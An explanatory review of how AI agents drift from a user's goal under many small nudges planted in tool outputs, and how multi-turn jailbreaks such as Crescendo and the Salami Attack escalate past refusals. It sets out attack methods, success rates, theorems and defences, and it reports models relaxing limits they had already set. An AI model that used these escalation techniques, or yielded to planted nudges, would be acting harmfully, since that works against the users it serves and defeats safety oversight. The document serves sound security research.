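# Gradual Drift of an AI Agent's Objective under Many Small Injected Nudges

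## How outside text can redirect an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out with a software tool and reads the result, until the task is complete. People use agents to search the web, sort email, write code and shop. Much of the text an agent reads comes from strangers, and an attacker who writes some of it can try to change what the agent does. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The best-known form is a single planted command. A less studied form spreads the influence over many passages, none of which reveals the attacker's full aim, so that the agent gradually departs from its assigned goal.

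### The loop and its context

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the cheapest suitable kettle in an online shop. The model starts with a text containing the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a list of available tools and the user's request. It uses this text to generate an action, such as a search for kettles. Ordinary software runs the search and adds both the action and the results to the text. The model then uses the whole text to generate its next action, such as opening a listing, reading the reviews or going back to try another listing. This repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of a tool call.

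Everything the model can see at a given step is its context. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, formalise the way it grows. Slightly simplified, their rule is

$$c_k = c_{k-1} \oplus (a_k, y_k),$$

where $a_k$ is the action at step $k$, $y_k$ is the tool output that comes back, and $\oplus$ means "append". The model picks its next action from $c_k$ and from nothing else. In this standard design the goal has no protected place of its own; the user's request is one passage near the top of a lengthening text. And a passage that enters at step 3 is still there at steps 4, 5 and 6, where the model processes it again before each new action.

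Wen and colleagues argue that this persistence helps attackers. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office tasks with planted commands, and grouped the attacks on an undefended agent by the step at which the command first reached it. In four-step tasks, the attack succeeded 60.53% of the time when the command arrived at the first step, 15.38% at the second, 5.88% at the third and never at the fourth. Repeated exposure to the command could explain this decline, but an agent that meets the command late also has fewer steps left in which to obey it, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations. It also covers only single commands, so it does not show what many small passages would do.

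OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's coding agent, notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in one turn and exhaust the context window, the maximum amount of text that a single call to the model can use. Developers therefore shorten the context. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) compares several ways to do this, including compaction, which replaces old material with a summary, and clearing old tool results. Clearing a tool result removes any passage planted in it. Compaction is less predictable, because the summary can keep the gist of the passage in the agent's own words, with no sign that the idea came from outside.

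### Why the model cannot simply tell data from instructions

Prompt injection may never be fully preventable, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a website's form and the database executes it as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so the data is never interpreted as a command. David C explains that no such fix exists for language models, because a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and that calculation doesn't distinguish instructions from data. He recommends that designers treat a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that someone without the model's privileges can manipulate it into using them.

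Developers use markers in the context to separate the system prompt, the user's messages and the tool outputs, and they train models to treat tool outputs as information rather than commands. This training makes models less likely to obey instructions in tool outputs, but it doesn't guarantee that they won't. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models judge who is speaking largely by how a passage sounds, even when its label indicates a different source.

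Prompt injection exploits the missing boundary between instructions and data. In direct injection, the attacker types to the model and tries to override the developer's instructions. In indirect injection, the attacker leaves text in a web page, email, file or product review that an agent will later fetch. The user then unknowingly sets off the attack by asking the agent to read that text. One planted page can reach the agents of many users.

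Agents can't ignore every instruction in a tool output, because ordinary tasks depend on such instructions. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, give the example of a website that asks for a confirmation code from the user's inbox. An agent that refuses to act on the request cannot finish the job. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, point out that most third-party instructions are similarly helpful, like a checkout page that requires a login, and that the same sentence deserves more trust in a shop's official interface than in its review section. So the agent has to judge each passage by where it appears and what it is for, and an attacker can try to influence that judgment.

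### One command or many nudges

In the kettle example, a blunt injection is a command on one product page to drop the search and do something else, such as send the user's payment details to an outside address. If the agent obeys, the attacker achieves their whole goal in one step. But the command is conspicuous because it has nothing to do with kettles, and it resembles the examples developers use to train models to resist such attacks.

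A gradual injection might have a more modest aim, such as getting the agent to buy a particular expensive brand. The search results praise the brand's reliability. A product page two steps later describes low prices as a warning sign. Some reviews imply that brand is the main thing that makes a kettle suitable. Each of these nudges looks much like ordinary online shop copy. The user's wording leaves room for them because the agent has to decide what "suitable" means. After a dozen pages, it may be ranking kettles by brand first and price second, although no passage contained an instruction to disregard the user. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a shopping agent of this kind in *AgentLAB* to illustrate the attack they call objective drifting.

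The idea has a precedent in multi-turn chatbot jailbreaks such as Crescendo, which use a series of small requests to get a model to give an answer it would refuse to give if asked directly.

A subtle attack need not be gradual, though, since one well-written email can be very subtle and still be a single injection. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that early attacks the company saw could be as simple as a direct instruction edited into a Wikipedia article, while the most effective recent ones look more like social engineering, the techniques fraudsters use to talk people into acting against their own interests. This is evidence that persuasion has become more useful to attackers than bare commands, but it doesn't show whether spreading the persuasion across many passages helps. Spreading it out also has disadvantages for the attacker, because more planted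 passages give a filter more chances to catch one, and the user's original request normally stays in the context the whole time.

### What the attacker can write, see and win

How dangerous these attacks are depends on the threat model, meaning the assumptions about what the attacker can do. Dhouib and colleagues let the attacker insert text into the output of one or more tools, but not change the system prompt, the user's request, the model's parameters or the procedure that turns its predictions into text. Wen and colleagues set nearly the same limits. Li and colleagues are stricter about realism. They plant text only where a real attacker could plausibly write, and they leave out details about specific users because most attackers target a broad population.

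These restrictions hinder a gradual attack more than a blunt command, which needs only one good spot. A gradual attack needs many spots, and the same agent has to encounter enough of them in a single run, or across several sessions with its memory intact. In an online shop, a seller controls one listing and perhaps a few reviews, while the shop's owner controls every page. An experiment that lets the attacker alter anything the agent reads therefore gives the attacker the owner's level of access, and its results will overstate what a seller could do.

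Attackers also differ in how much feedback they get from the agent. Dhouib and colleagues study static attacks, in which the planted text is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on the model under attack. In Jiang and colleagues' threat model, the attacker watches the agent and adapts each new passage to what it does. They distinguish a black-box setting, where the attacker sees only the agent's actions and responses, from a white-box setting, where the attacker can also read its reasoning. (In machine-learning security, "white-box" more often means access to the model's parameters.) Someone who left a comment on a forum last month gets neither kind of feedback, but a website operator gets a good deal from the server's record of which pages the agent requests, and can change what the server sends next.

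Success is the hardest of these terms to define. For a blunt injection, a program can check the state of the simulated world at the end of the run to see whether, for example, an email was sent or money was transferred. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended action happened. Dhouib and colleagues also report the share of attacked runs in which the agent still completes the user's task, because an agent that gives up early will have a low attack success rate but be useless.

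With drift, the end state tells less. An agent that buys the second-cheapest kettle may have yielded to the nudges, or it may have made a mistake it would have made anyway. Only a baseline run, the same task without the nudges, can tell the two apart, and one baseline run is not enough, because models usually choose their words with some randomness and two clean runs can end differently. Wen and colleagues define an injection as having occurred when the record of a run diverges at all from its clean counterpart. Taken literally, that would count a harmless detour, or plain chance. Dhouib and colleagues' condition for a successful defence suits drift better. They write it as

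$$B_{\theta}(\tilde{c}) \equiv B_{\theta_0}(c),$$

which means that the defended model $\theta$, given the context with planted text $\tilde{c}$, should reach the user's goal and the attacker's goal as often, and in the same combinations, as the original model $\theta_0$ does with the clean context $c$. The comparison is between rates over many runs, and it allows for the attacker's outcome sometimes coming about by accident.

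### OWASP's threat T6

OWASP, a non-profit organisation best known for its lists of common security flaws in web software, also publishes a catalogue of threats to agents, *Agentic AI* (2025). Threat T6 is "Intent Breaking & Goal Manipulation", which the guide attributes to the lack of separation between data and instructions. In one scenario, "Gradual Plan Injection", an attacker feeds subtle sub-goals into an agent's planning one after another, and the agent drifts from its original objectives while its reasoning still looks logical. Other scenarios include "Direct Plan Injection", where the attacker tells a chatbot to ignore its instructions and misuse its tools, and "Indirect Plan Injection", where a tool output carries hidden instructions that the agent mistakes for part of its job.

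The names overlap somewhat. "Gradual" describes the pace of an attack and "indirect" describes its route, so nudges scattered over web pages are both. More importantly, the entry only describes a scenario, with no test on any model, no success rate and no comparison with the other two. It shows only that security specialists found the attack plausible enough to list.

To counter T6, OWASP recommends validating an agent's plans, limiting how it reflects on and revises them, and having a second model audit its behaviour for significant departures from the goal. A playbook that covers T6 and two other threats adds restricting tool access, checking that goals stay consistent, tracking how often an agent tries to change its goals, and keeping logs that nobody can alter.

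### Drift, attack and an ordinary change of plan

An agent can also drift from its task without an attacker, which is called accidental goal drift. For example, an agent asked to find the cheapest suitable kettle might start favouring high ratings after forty listings, even if none contains planted text. OWASP puts roughly this kind of behaviour under a separate threat, T7, which covers misaligned strategies that arise without direct malicious input, although the guide's longer description of T7 also includes attackers. The purchase may look the same as one an attacker caused, so distinguishing the two requires a baseline of runs without nudges. Accidental drift also occurs in those runs, and only the additional drift in runs with nudges is due to the attack.

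An agent can legitimately change its plan while keeping the same goal. If the cheapest kettle turns out to have the wrong plug, a competent agent moves on to the next cheapest. A defence that forbids departures from the first plan would block this too, but this drawback tends not to show up in older tests. Li and colleagues count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as needing any replanning, so an agent that rigidly follows its first plan looks both safe and capable there. They built all 60 tasks in their own benchmark to require replanning.

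A planted lie is an awkward case because it can change what the agent buys without changing its objective. Suppose the page for the cheapest kettle falsely reports a safety recall, so the agent buys the next cheapest, which happens to be the attacker's. The attacker made the sale even though the agent reasoned properly from a false premise. OpenAI compares detecting such content to detecting a lie or misinformation, often without the necessary context. One way to tell whether the lie changed more than a single belief is to watch how the agent handles the remaining listings. If it still chooses the cheapest kettle it believes is safe, it has been deceived about one kettle but is still working for the user.

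## How multi-turn jailbreaks escalate by small requests

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is any way of getting an answer despite that training. Some jailbreaks use a single message, often a strange one that a filter can learn to recognise. Multi-turn jailbreaks build up to the request over a conversation, and they are the most similar well-studied attack to gradual injection. A jailbreaker is the user, whose requests the model normally follows, and has to get past a refusal. An attacker who plants nudges in web pages lacks the user's advantage and has to compete with the user's request, but may want something no model would refuse, such as buying a more expensive kettle.

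### Crescendo

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced Crescendo, the best-known multi-turn method. The user starts with a harmless question on a subject close to the forbidden one. The model answers at some length, and the user then asks for more about something in that answer. After a few rounds, the conversation contains a lot of text close to the forbidden content, and the model has written nearly all of it.

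When the model refuses, the attacker backtracks by withdrawing the last message and trying another. This deletes the refusal from the context, so the model next replies to a history in which it has always cooperated. Attackers who rely on planted text cannot backtrack. A website operator, for example, can change the next page an agent fetches, but cannot erase a suspicious remark the agent made about the previous one.

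Russinovich and colleagues compare the method to the foot-in-the-door effect in psychology, in which people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one later. The comparison fits the pattern of the attack, but the cause is less clear. Later experiments on the model's internal activity give some reason to doubt that the cause is similar.

Crescendo's inventors first ran the attack by hand on seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, trying ten forbidden tasks on each model, with at most four attempts per task. They succeeded in 69 of the 70 cases, although in two cases a separate filter on Google's chat service caught the finished text. The results show that models of that generation were vulnerable to the attack, but not how often it would work for someone less familiar with the method.

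An automated version of Crescendo gives a better idea of how often it succeeds. GPT-4 wrote the attacker's messages, reading each reply before writing the next, for up to ten rounds and with up to ten withdrawals. It also judged the results. On 50 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, with ten runs each, Crescendo succeeded in 56.2% of runs against GPT-4 and 82.6% against Gemini Pro. Four other methods succeeded in 22.0% to 40.0% of runs against GPT-4 and 24.0% to 42.4% against Gemini Pro.

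Russinovich and colleagues summarise Crescendo's advantage as 29–61% on GPT-4 and 49–71% on Gemini Pro. These figures express each gap as a share of Crescendo's own success rate. In percentage points, the gaps are 16 to 34 on GPT-4 and 40 to 59 on Gemini Pro. They are smaller still if a request counts as broken when any of the ten runs succeeds, which is the measure a patient attacker would care about. By that measure, Crescendo scores 98% on GPT-4 against 86% for the next best method, and 100% on Gemini Pro against 92%.

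This is weaker evidence for gradual escalation than it first appears. Two of the rival methods also build up to their target over several questions, so the comparison isn't simply between multi-step and single-step attacks. Crescendo can also withdraw and retry many times within a single run, and some of its margin may come from those extra tries.

### What the earlier replies contribute

Russinovich and colleagues used Llama 2 70B to study why the method works because they could read its word probabilities directly. They chose a mild target, a paragraph containing a swear word. They first requested a broad history of the subject, then a narrower history, and then the paragraph. They measured compliance by the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure" rather than the "I" of "I cannot".

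| Requests in the conversation | Success of the last request |
|---|---|
| Narrow history only | 36.2% |
| Broad history, narrow history | 99.99% |
| Narrow history, paragraph | 17.3% |
| Broad history, narrow history, paragraph | 99.9% |
| The same three, but the last names the word outright | under 1% |

The opening request makes a large difference, even two steps later. Without it, the final request usually fails even after the model has answered the narrower one, which suggests that the effects of the requests accumulate. But in the last row, the model had the same history and almost always refused what amounts to the same request, because the request named the word instead of referring back to it. If the conversation had made the model generally more willing to swear, the wording should have mattered much less. In this case, the earlier steps seem to have made the model more likely to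 comply with one particular phrasing.

A follow-up test supports accumulation more directly. The researchers fed the model's last reply before the final request back to it one sentence at a time and measured the probability of compliance after each addition. The probability rose as the text grew. It still reached 100% after they removed the most influential sentence, and removing other influential sentences gave similar results, so no single sentence was responsible. But the rise faltered where the model's own text included a reminder that the word was controversial.

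Ordinary text prediction may explain much of this, since a model trained on human writing continues in the style of the preceding text. In another test on the same model, the researchers added increasingly angry sentences to a friendly line of dialogue, and the model became more likely to continue with a particular obscenity. All these measurements come from a single model and a mild kind of forbidden text, and the first word of a reply is only a proxy for the rest of its content.

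### Circuit breakers and the model's internal activity

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called a representation, for every token. A classifier can often identify from this representation what kind of text the model is handling.

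Circuit breakers, a defence that Zou and colleagues developed in 2024, act on these representations. The developer makes a copy of a model and trains it on two collections of conversations. On harmless ones, the training keeps the copy's representations close to the original's. On harmful ones, it pushes them away, using the penalty

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(r_{\text{original}},\, r_{\text{copy}})\big).$$

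The cosine is 1 when the two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the penalty disappears once the representations reach a right angle. The aim is to interrupt harmful text even if the model fails to refuse. The model may switch to gibberish partway through because it has lost the internal states it needs to continue.

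Zou and colleagues reported that circuit breakers held a variety of single-turn attacks, of kinds absent from the training, to an average success rate of 3.8%. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran automated Crescendo attacks on the same protected model, a version of Llama 3 8B, with ten harmful objectives and 20 attempts planned for each. Crescendo succeeded in 54.2% of attempts, about ten percentage points below its 64.2% success rate against the unprotected model. This comparison is cleaner than one with the 3.8% figure, which comes from a different study with different requests and judges. Success rates on the protected model ranged from 7.1% to 94.4%, depending on the objective.

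For the internal analysis, the team carried out five successful attacks by hand. They trained a classifier on single exchanges to distinguish the model's representations of harmful and harmless text, and it was over 99% accurate on held-out examples. Then they took the final, harmful reply from each attack and varied how much of the preceding conversation the model could see, keeping the wording of the reply the same.

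The classifier generally labelled less of the reply as harmful when more of the conversation was in view. With the full conversation, the representations were closer to those of harmless text. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same content, the share labelled harmful rose considerably. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that each request in a Crescendo attack lacks an explicit sign of harm, so the model's internal state stays in the region it occupies during ordinary conversation and triggers neither a refusal nor the circuit breaker.

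In most of the five attacks, the sharpest fall came when the model could see two turns instead of one. Adding older turns had less effect, so the change was not especially gradual. This suggests that much of the effect comes from the latest exchange before the final request, and that a nudge from thirty steps earlier may do little for an attacker.

In another test, the researchers put the entire conversation, including the model's earlier replies, into a single user message. The model's internal representations were nearly identical, and the attack generally still worked. The foot-in-the-door effect in people is supposed to depend on their having agreed to something themselves, but the model behaved much the same when the user merely supplied a record of it agreeing. However, the pasted replies still read like a model's writing, and Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion suggests that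 this may be enough for the model to treat them as its own.

For gradual injection, the single-message result suggests that outside text can replace the model's own replies, which helps an attacker who can only plant text. But if one message can hold the whole escalation, spreading it over many may be unnecessary. When the model's earlier replies were hidden from it, the classifier rated the final reply as more harmful in some attacks and about the same in others, so the user's requests probably account for much of the effect.

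All five attacks succeeded, so the analysis can't show whether failed attacks look different inside the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledge that their classifier was trained only on single exchanges, so it might be detecting some other difference between these and longer conversations.

### Sequences written in advance

A Crescendo attacker reads each reply before writing the next message. Someone who plants text on a website often can't see the replies, so it matters whether a sequence of small steps still works when the attacker writes it all in advance. *The Salami Slicing Threat* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with the Salami Attack, named after the fraud in which someone steals a large sum through many imperceptibly small transfers.

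In the fixed version, a language model writes the whole sequence beforehand. The sequence starts with a safe request, followed by a few small escalations, each of which the attacker repeats. Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier multi-turn methods depend on a final message that states the harmful request, which a filter can catch, and that their method never needs such a message. They support the idea with a theorem about steps that each stay below a refusal threshold, and they propose a defence, Cumulative Query Auditing, that evaluates all the user's requests together. They also built an adaptive version, in which several models work together to analyze the target's replies and revise the plan within a limit of five messages.

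They tested five models on AdvBench and two smaller collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, 820 requests in all. The success rates on the 520 AdvBench requests were:

| Target model | Fixed, 5 messages | Fixed, 10 messages | Adaptive | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.9% | 90.4% | 95.8% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.2% | 91.5% | 94.6% | 73.5% |
| GLM-4.5 | 91.3% | 93.3% | 98.8% | 69.4% |
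| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 96.7% | 98.1% | 76.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 95.2% | 97.7% | 99.2% | 80.0% |

Across all three collections, the fixed five-message sequence succeeded between 81.0% and 96.0% of the time, the ten-message sequence between 87.0% and 97.7%, and the adaptive version between 90.5% and 99.2%. Crescendo's success rate ranged from 58.3% to 89.5%.

Reading the model's replies helps an attacker but isn't necessary. Conversations adapted to one model are also less effective on others. Zhang and colleagues developed Crescendo conversations against GPT-4o and replayed them on other models. Success fell 13 to 24 points below that of conversations tailored to each model, and reached only 36.0% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed Salami sequences avoided this loss because nobody had tailored them to a particular model, which is encouraging for an attacker who must write everything in advance. However,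 every message in these tests arrived in the intended order, as a request from the user, and the model answered each one. An agent browsing a shop may read the planted pages in any order or skip some of them.

Going from five messages to ten raised the success rate by at most 6.5 points, and made no difference in three of the fifteen combinations of model and collection. Success rates were already so high that there was little room for improvement. Zhang and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if any reply met the harmful request, so longer sequences had more chances to succeed. On a sample of 100 AdvBench requests, successful five-message attacks needed an average of 3.9 messages against GPT-4o and 2.6 against GLM-4.5.

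Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, found much the same with Crescendo. They ran 7,525 automated attacks on four open-weight models, allowing eight turns and two withdrawals each. Of these attacks, 69.6% succeeded, taking 3.3 turns on average. Their counts imply that only about one success in eight took six turns or more. "Gradual" in the jailbreak literature therefore usually means three or four messages. An agent that reads forty product pages is well outside the range of these experiments, and their results give no reason to assume that the pressure would keep building over that many pages.

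Zhang and colleagues' high success rates should be treated with some caution. GPT-4 both wrote the attacks and judged them. The comparison of text models also gives no rate for the same requests asked directly, so it is hard to tell how much of the success came from escalation. Zhang and colleagues report that some of the requests weren't really harmful, and they give this as the main reason for the failures they examined. They also say that policy constraints prevented them from testing OpenAI's o1 and o3 or any Claude model.

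### Resistance in newer models

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments. System cards, the reports on a model's abilities and safety tests that developers publish at release, are a better guide to current models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes attacks on both, which share one underlying model but have different levels of protection. Fable, the public version, has classifiers that check for dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests and can block them.

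In one cybersecurity test, an automated attacker could call the protected model up to 400 times, see when a message had been blocked, and rewind the conversation to an earlier point, much as a Crescendo attacker backtracks. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as its predecessor, Fable 5. Human testers at Trajectory Labs made over 6,500 requests to the model over roughly 74 hours without getting a complete working exploit from it alone. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to try to get answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 questions with both harmful and legitimate uses. The attacker got useful information on two questions, both from the second group.

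These results are far below the success rates in the academic experiments, but that doesn't by itself show that the model resists escalation better. Anthropic tested a model together with its classifiers, in a field where those classifiers are strict, while Zhang and colleagues' main comparison used no added defences.

Trajectory Labs also reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of them, the testers had divided a task into defensive or educational requests that Anthropic's rules allow individually. Four of the ten led to a working exploit, all with help from a weaker model. This method involves no drift, because the protected model never saw the overall objective and so had no reason to behave differently from one request to the next.

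Anthropic tests gradual steering separately, without the additional protections it uses in its products. Its policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user over a whole conversation. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout. In the 160 new test conversations on influence operations, even partial help towards the harmful result counts as a failure.

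Progress on these tests during 2026 looks modest. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 tended to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in a conversation than previous models. In July, it described Claude Opus 5's multi-turn behaviour as in line with that of Opus 4.8. In September, Mythos 5.1 performed about as well as Mythos 5 overall but worse on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. The system prompt of Anthropic's chat service improved Mythos 5.1's results. Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.2, on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

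The experts who read the September conversations noticed that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Anthropic says these lapses were not pervasive, but that the model still needs to get better at sustaining its judgement over a long conversation. Of the two lapses, relaxing a limit is closer to goal drift, because the model had already recognised the problem and stated a limit, and further conversation was enough to change it.

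## When small steps add up and when they do not

Forty small nudges can achieve more than a single nudge only if part of each one's effect remains when the next arrives. Zhang and colleagues, who devised the Salami Attack, proved a theorem about the case where the effects add up without loss. The proof is only a few lines long, so the assumptions are the more interesting part.

### The Salami Slicing theorem

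Let $H(c)$ be a score for how harmful a conversation $c$ is, with 0 for an empty one. When the user sends a message $p$ and the model replies with $r$, the exchange adds

$$\Delta(p, c) = H(c \oplus p \oplus r) - H(c).$$

Zhang and colleagues assume that the only effect of safety training is to make the model refuse any message whose $\Delta$ exceeds a threshold $T$. A refusal leaves the score unchanged.

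The theorem also requires an opening message and a fixed minimum $m > 0$ such that, however the conversation has gone since the opening, some next message satisfies $m < \Delta < T$. If this holds, then for any target $h$, some sequence of messages takes the conversation past $h$ without a refusal.

To prove it, let the attacker send the opening message and then, at every turn, a message of the kind the condition guarantees. The model never refuses, because every $\Delta$ is below $T$. Each exchange adds more than $m$, so the total exceeds $nm$ after $n$ exchanges. The attacker continues until $nm$ is at least $h$.

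Suppose the model refuses any message that shifts its objective by more than 0.30, and the attacker needs a total shift of 1.0. The model would refuse a single message that made the whole shift, but nine messages that each add 0.12 would bring the total to 1.08. Steps of 0.30, the largest the model accepts, would need only four messages. If the developer halves the threshold to 0.15, the nine-step attack still works. A threshold of 0.10 would block it, but the attacker could switch to steps of 0.09 and reach the target in twelve. Under these assumptions, a stricter check on each step can make the attack longer but never stops it, as long as some smaller step is available.

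The minimum step size has to be fixed. If the steps halve each time, from 0.12 to 0.06 to 0.03 and so on, the model never refuses and the attacker never runs out of steps, but the total never reaches 0.24.

### Whether another step is always available

This condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. It also implies that harm has no upper limit, so it must fail near the top of any bounded scale. On the 1-to-10 scale that Zhang and colleagues use in their experiments, for example, a conversation at 9.9 cannot gain another 0.5. This is easy to fix by requiring further steps only until the conversation reaches the attacker's target. But whether those steps exist depends on the target and the model, and the theorem doesn't establish that they do. Zhang and colleagues describe the theorem as a "conceptual framework" rather than an account of real scenarios.

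They also report that the harm stops accumulating when a model's replies depart from what the attacker expected, because messages written in advance no longer fit the conversation.

There are two more reasons to doubt that an attacker can always move the kettle-buying agent another step. The tenth review praising a brand's reliability probably influences the agent less than the first. Some targets also can't be reached by small steps. Product copy can move the agent from "cheapest" to "cheapest reliable" to "this brand", but it is hard to think of an innocent-looking passage halfway between buying a kettle and sending the user's card details to a stranger, so at some point the attacker has to ask for the details openly.

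### Whether the safeguard judges only the latest step

Zhang and colleagues looked for this inside Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open-weight model that Meta released in 2023. The model's attention heads determine how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one. Earlier research had identified one head, in the second layer, as important for refusals. Zhang and colleagues ran the ten-message Salami Attack on 50 AdvBench requests and recorded how strongly this head attended to each of the attacker's messages while the model wrote its final harmful reply. Excluding the safe opening message, the last message received the most attention per token in 96% of the attacks.

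That is weak evidence for a claim about safeguards in general. The head is one of about a thousand in the model, and it may still attend to earlier messages even though the latest gets the most attention. Zhang and colleagues give no figures for ordinary conversations, where the same head might favour the latest message just as strongly. The ten-message attack also sends each escalation three times in a row, so a head that concentrates on the last message loses no information by neglecting the two identical ones before it.

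The other experiment compared the model's internal activity in layers 7 and 14 at the end of each message by reducing it to two dimensions and plotting it. Direct requests that the model refused formed a separate cluster. The Salami Attack messages drifted away from the ordinary cluster over the rounds but never entered the refusal cluster. This fits the idea that the attack stays clear of a refusal boundary. But the plot leaves out nearly all of the model's several thousand dimensions, including any in which the accumulated harm might be obvious.

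Their tests of defences on GPT-4o are more informative. When GPT-4 screened incoming messages, the success rate of the five-message Salami Attack on JailbreakBench fell only from 87% to 84%, while Crescendo's fell from 64% to 42%. So a message filter can let small steps through. But their defence, Cumulative Query Auditing, which reviews all the requests together, blocked at least 44.8% of the Salami Attacks. Some safeguards check only the latest step, but developers can change that. Anthropic also observed that Claude Sonnet 5 raises concerns about a request's end goal earlier than previous models, which suggests that a 2023 model is a poor guide to how newer models respond to small steps.

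Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a Crescendo conversation generally still works when pasted in as a single message, which is harder to reconcile with the theorem. Under the theorem, that message adds all the harm at once, so the model should refuse it as it would refuse a direct request for the same content. In those attacks, the way the conversation framed the final request seems to have mattered more than the division into steps.

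### What happens if the effects fade

$H$ scores a transcript, and harmful text stays there once the model has written it, so a total that never falls is reasonable for a jailbreaker who wants to collect that text. Drift in an agent concerns what it will do next, and an agent that has moved towards a competing goal can move back. The planted text usually stays in the context, but its influence may weaken as other text accumulates.

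The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any experiment. Let $s_n$ be the agent's shift towards the competing goal after $n$ nudges. Each nudge adds $d$, and a share $k$ of the earlier shift survives each step:

$$s_n = k\,s_{n-1} + d.$$

With $k = 1$, nothing fades and the theorem's arithmetic applies. With $k = 0.8$ and the same steps of 0.12, the shift levels off:

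| Nudges so far | Shift if nothing fades | Shift if 80% survives each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 1.08 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 2.40 | 0.59 |

The ceiling is $d/(1-k)$, or 0.12 divided by 0.2, which is 0.6. At that level, the agent loses 20% of 0.6 at each step, which is the same 0.12 that the next nudge adds, so no number of nudges will take it to 1.0.

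A gradual attack can still work when nudges fade, but only if the steps are large enough. With 80% survival, drift can pass 1.0 only if each step adds more than 0.20. Steps of 0.30, which the safeguard in the earlier example would barely accept, pass 1.0 at the fifth nudge. A safeguard that kept every step below 0.20 would stop the attack completely, whereas under the theorem it would only delay it.

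If only every third page contains a nudge, the shift never rises above about 0.25, because it fades on the pages in between. An attacker who controls a few reviews in a large shop is in roughly this position.

On the other hand, the attacker may not need a lasting shift of 1.0. If a shift of 0.5 would change which kettle the agent buys, nine nudges are enough. The attacker still makes the sale even if the shift fades as soon as the agent has paid.

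### Context equilibria

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, proposed a more general model of this kind and tried to fit it to data. They write the divergence between a model's behaviour and its goal at turn $t$ as $D_t$, which changes by the rule

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t.$$

Here $g$ is a systematic push up or down that depends on the current divergence, $\eta_t$ is random noise of limited size, and $\delta_t$ is the effect of any reminder of the goal. The fading illustration is the case $g(D) = 0.12 - 0.2D$ without noise or reminders. The Salami theorem corresponds to a $g$ that never drops below some positive minimum. Dongre and colleagues argue that real conversations have an equilibrium, a level at which the divergence on average neither rises nor falls.

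$D_t$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the tested model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference for good behaviour. It is zero when the two models give every next token the same probability, and it grows as their predictions differ more.

In one experiment, the model had to rewrite a passage over eight turns, keeping to exactly three bullet points, a formal academic tone and a word limit. From the second turn on, each request included a conflicting instruction, such as a call for a more conversational style, and the conflict grew stronger over time. In an example from the paper with a 130-word limit, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 118 words on the first turn and 170 on the second. It wrote 160 on the third, so the second conflicting instruction did not take it further over the limit. After a reminder on the fourth turn, it returned to 125.

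The divergence fluctuated around a different level for each model and didn't keep growing. To estimate that level, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line, $D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$, and took a negative slope $b$ as evidence of a force that pulls the model back. The slope also implies how much of any excess divergence survives to the next turn, namely $1 + b$. A survival rate of 80% would give a slope of −0.2. The fitted slopes are much steeper:

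| Model | Reminders | Slope $b$ | Share carried over, $1+b$ | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no | −0.957 | 4% | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | −1.250 | −25% | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no | −1.049 | −5% | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | yes | −1.007 | −1% | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | −1.432 | −43% | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | −2.444 | −144% | 17.6 |

A slope of −1 means that this turn's divergence does not help predict the next turn's. Random scatter around a constant level would also produce this slope, because an unusually high value tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. The fits for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 70B without reminders are therefore weak evidence for a force that corrects accumulated drift, since they show hardly any accumulation. The slope of −2.444 can't describe an equilibrium, because a slope below −2 predicts swings that get larger every turn. Eight turns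 provide only seven turn-to-turn changes, so it would be unwise to read much into any one of these slopes.

Dongre and colleagues also report that reminders consistently lowered the equilibrium. For Llama 3.1 70B, however, their own estimate rose from 14.8 to 15.7.

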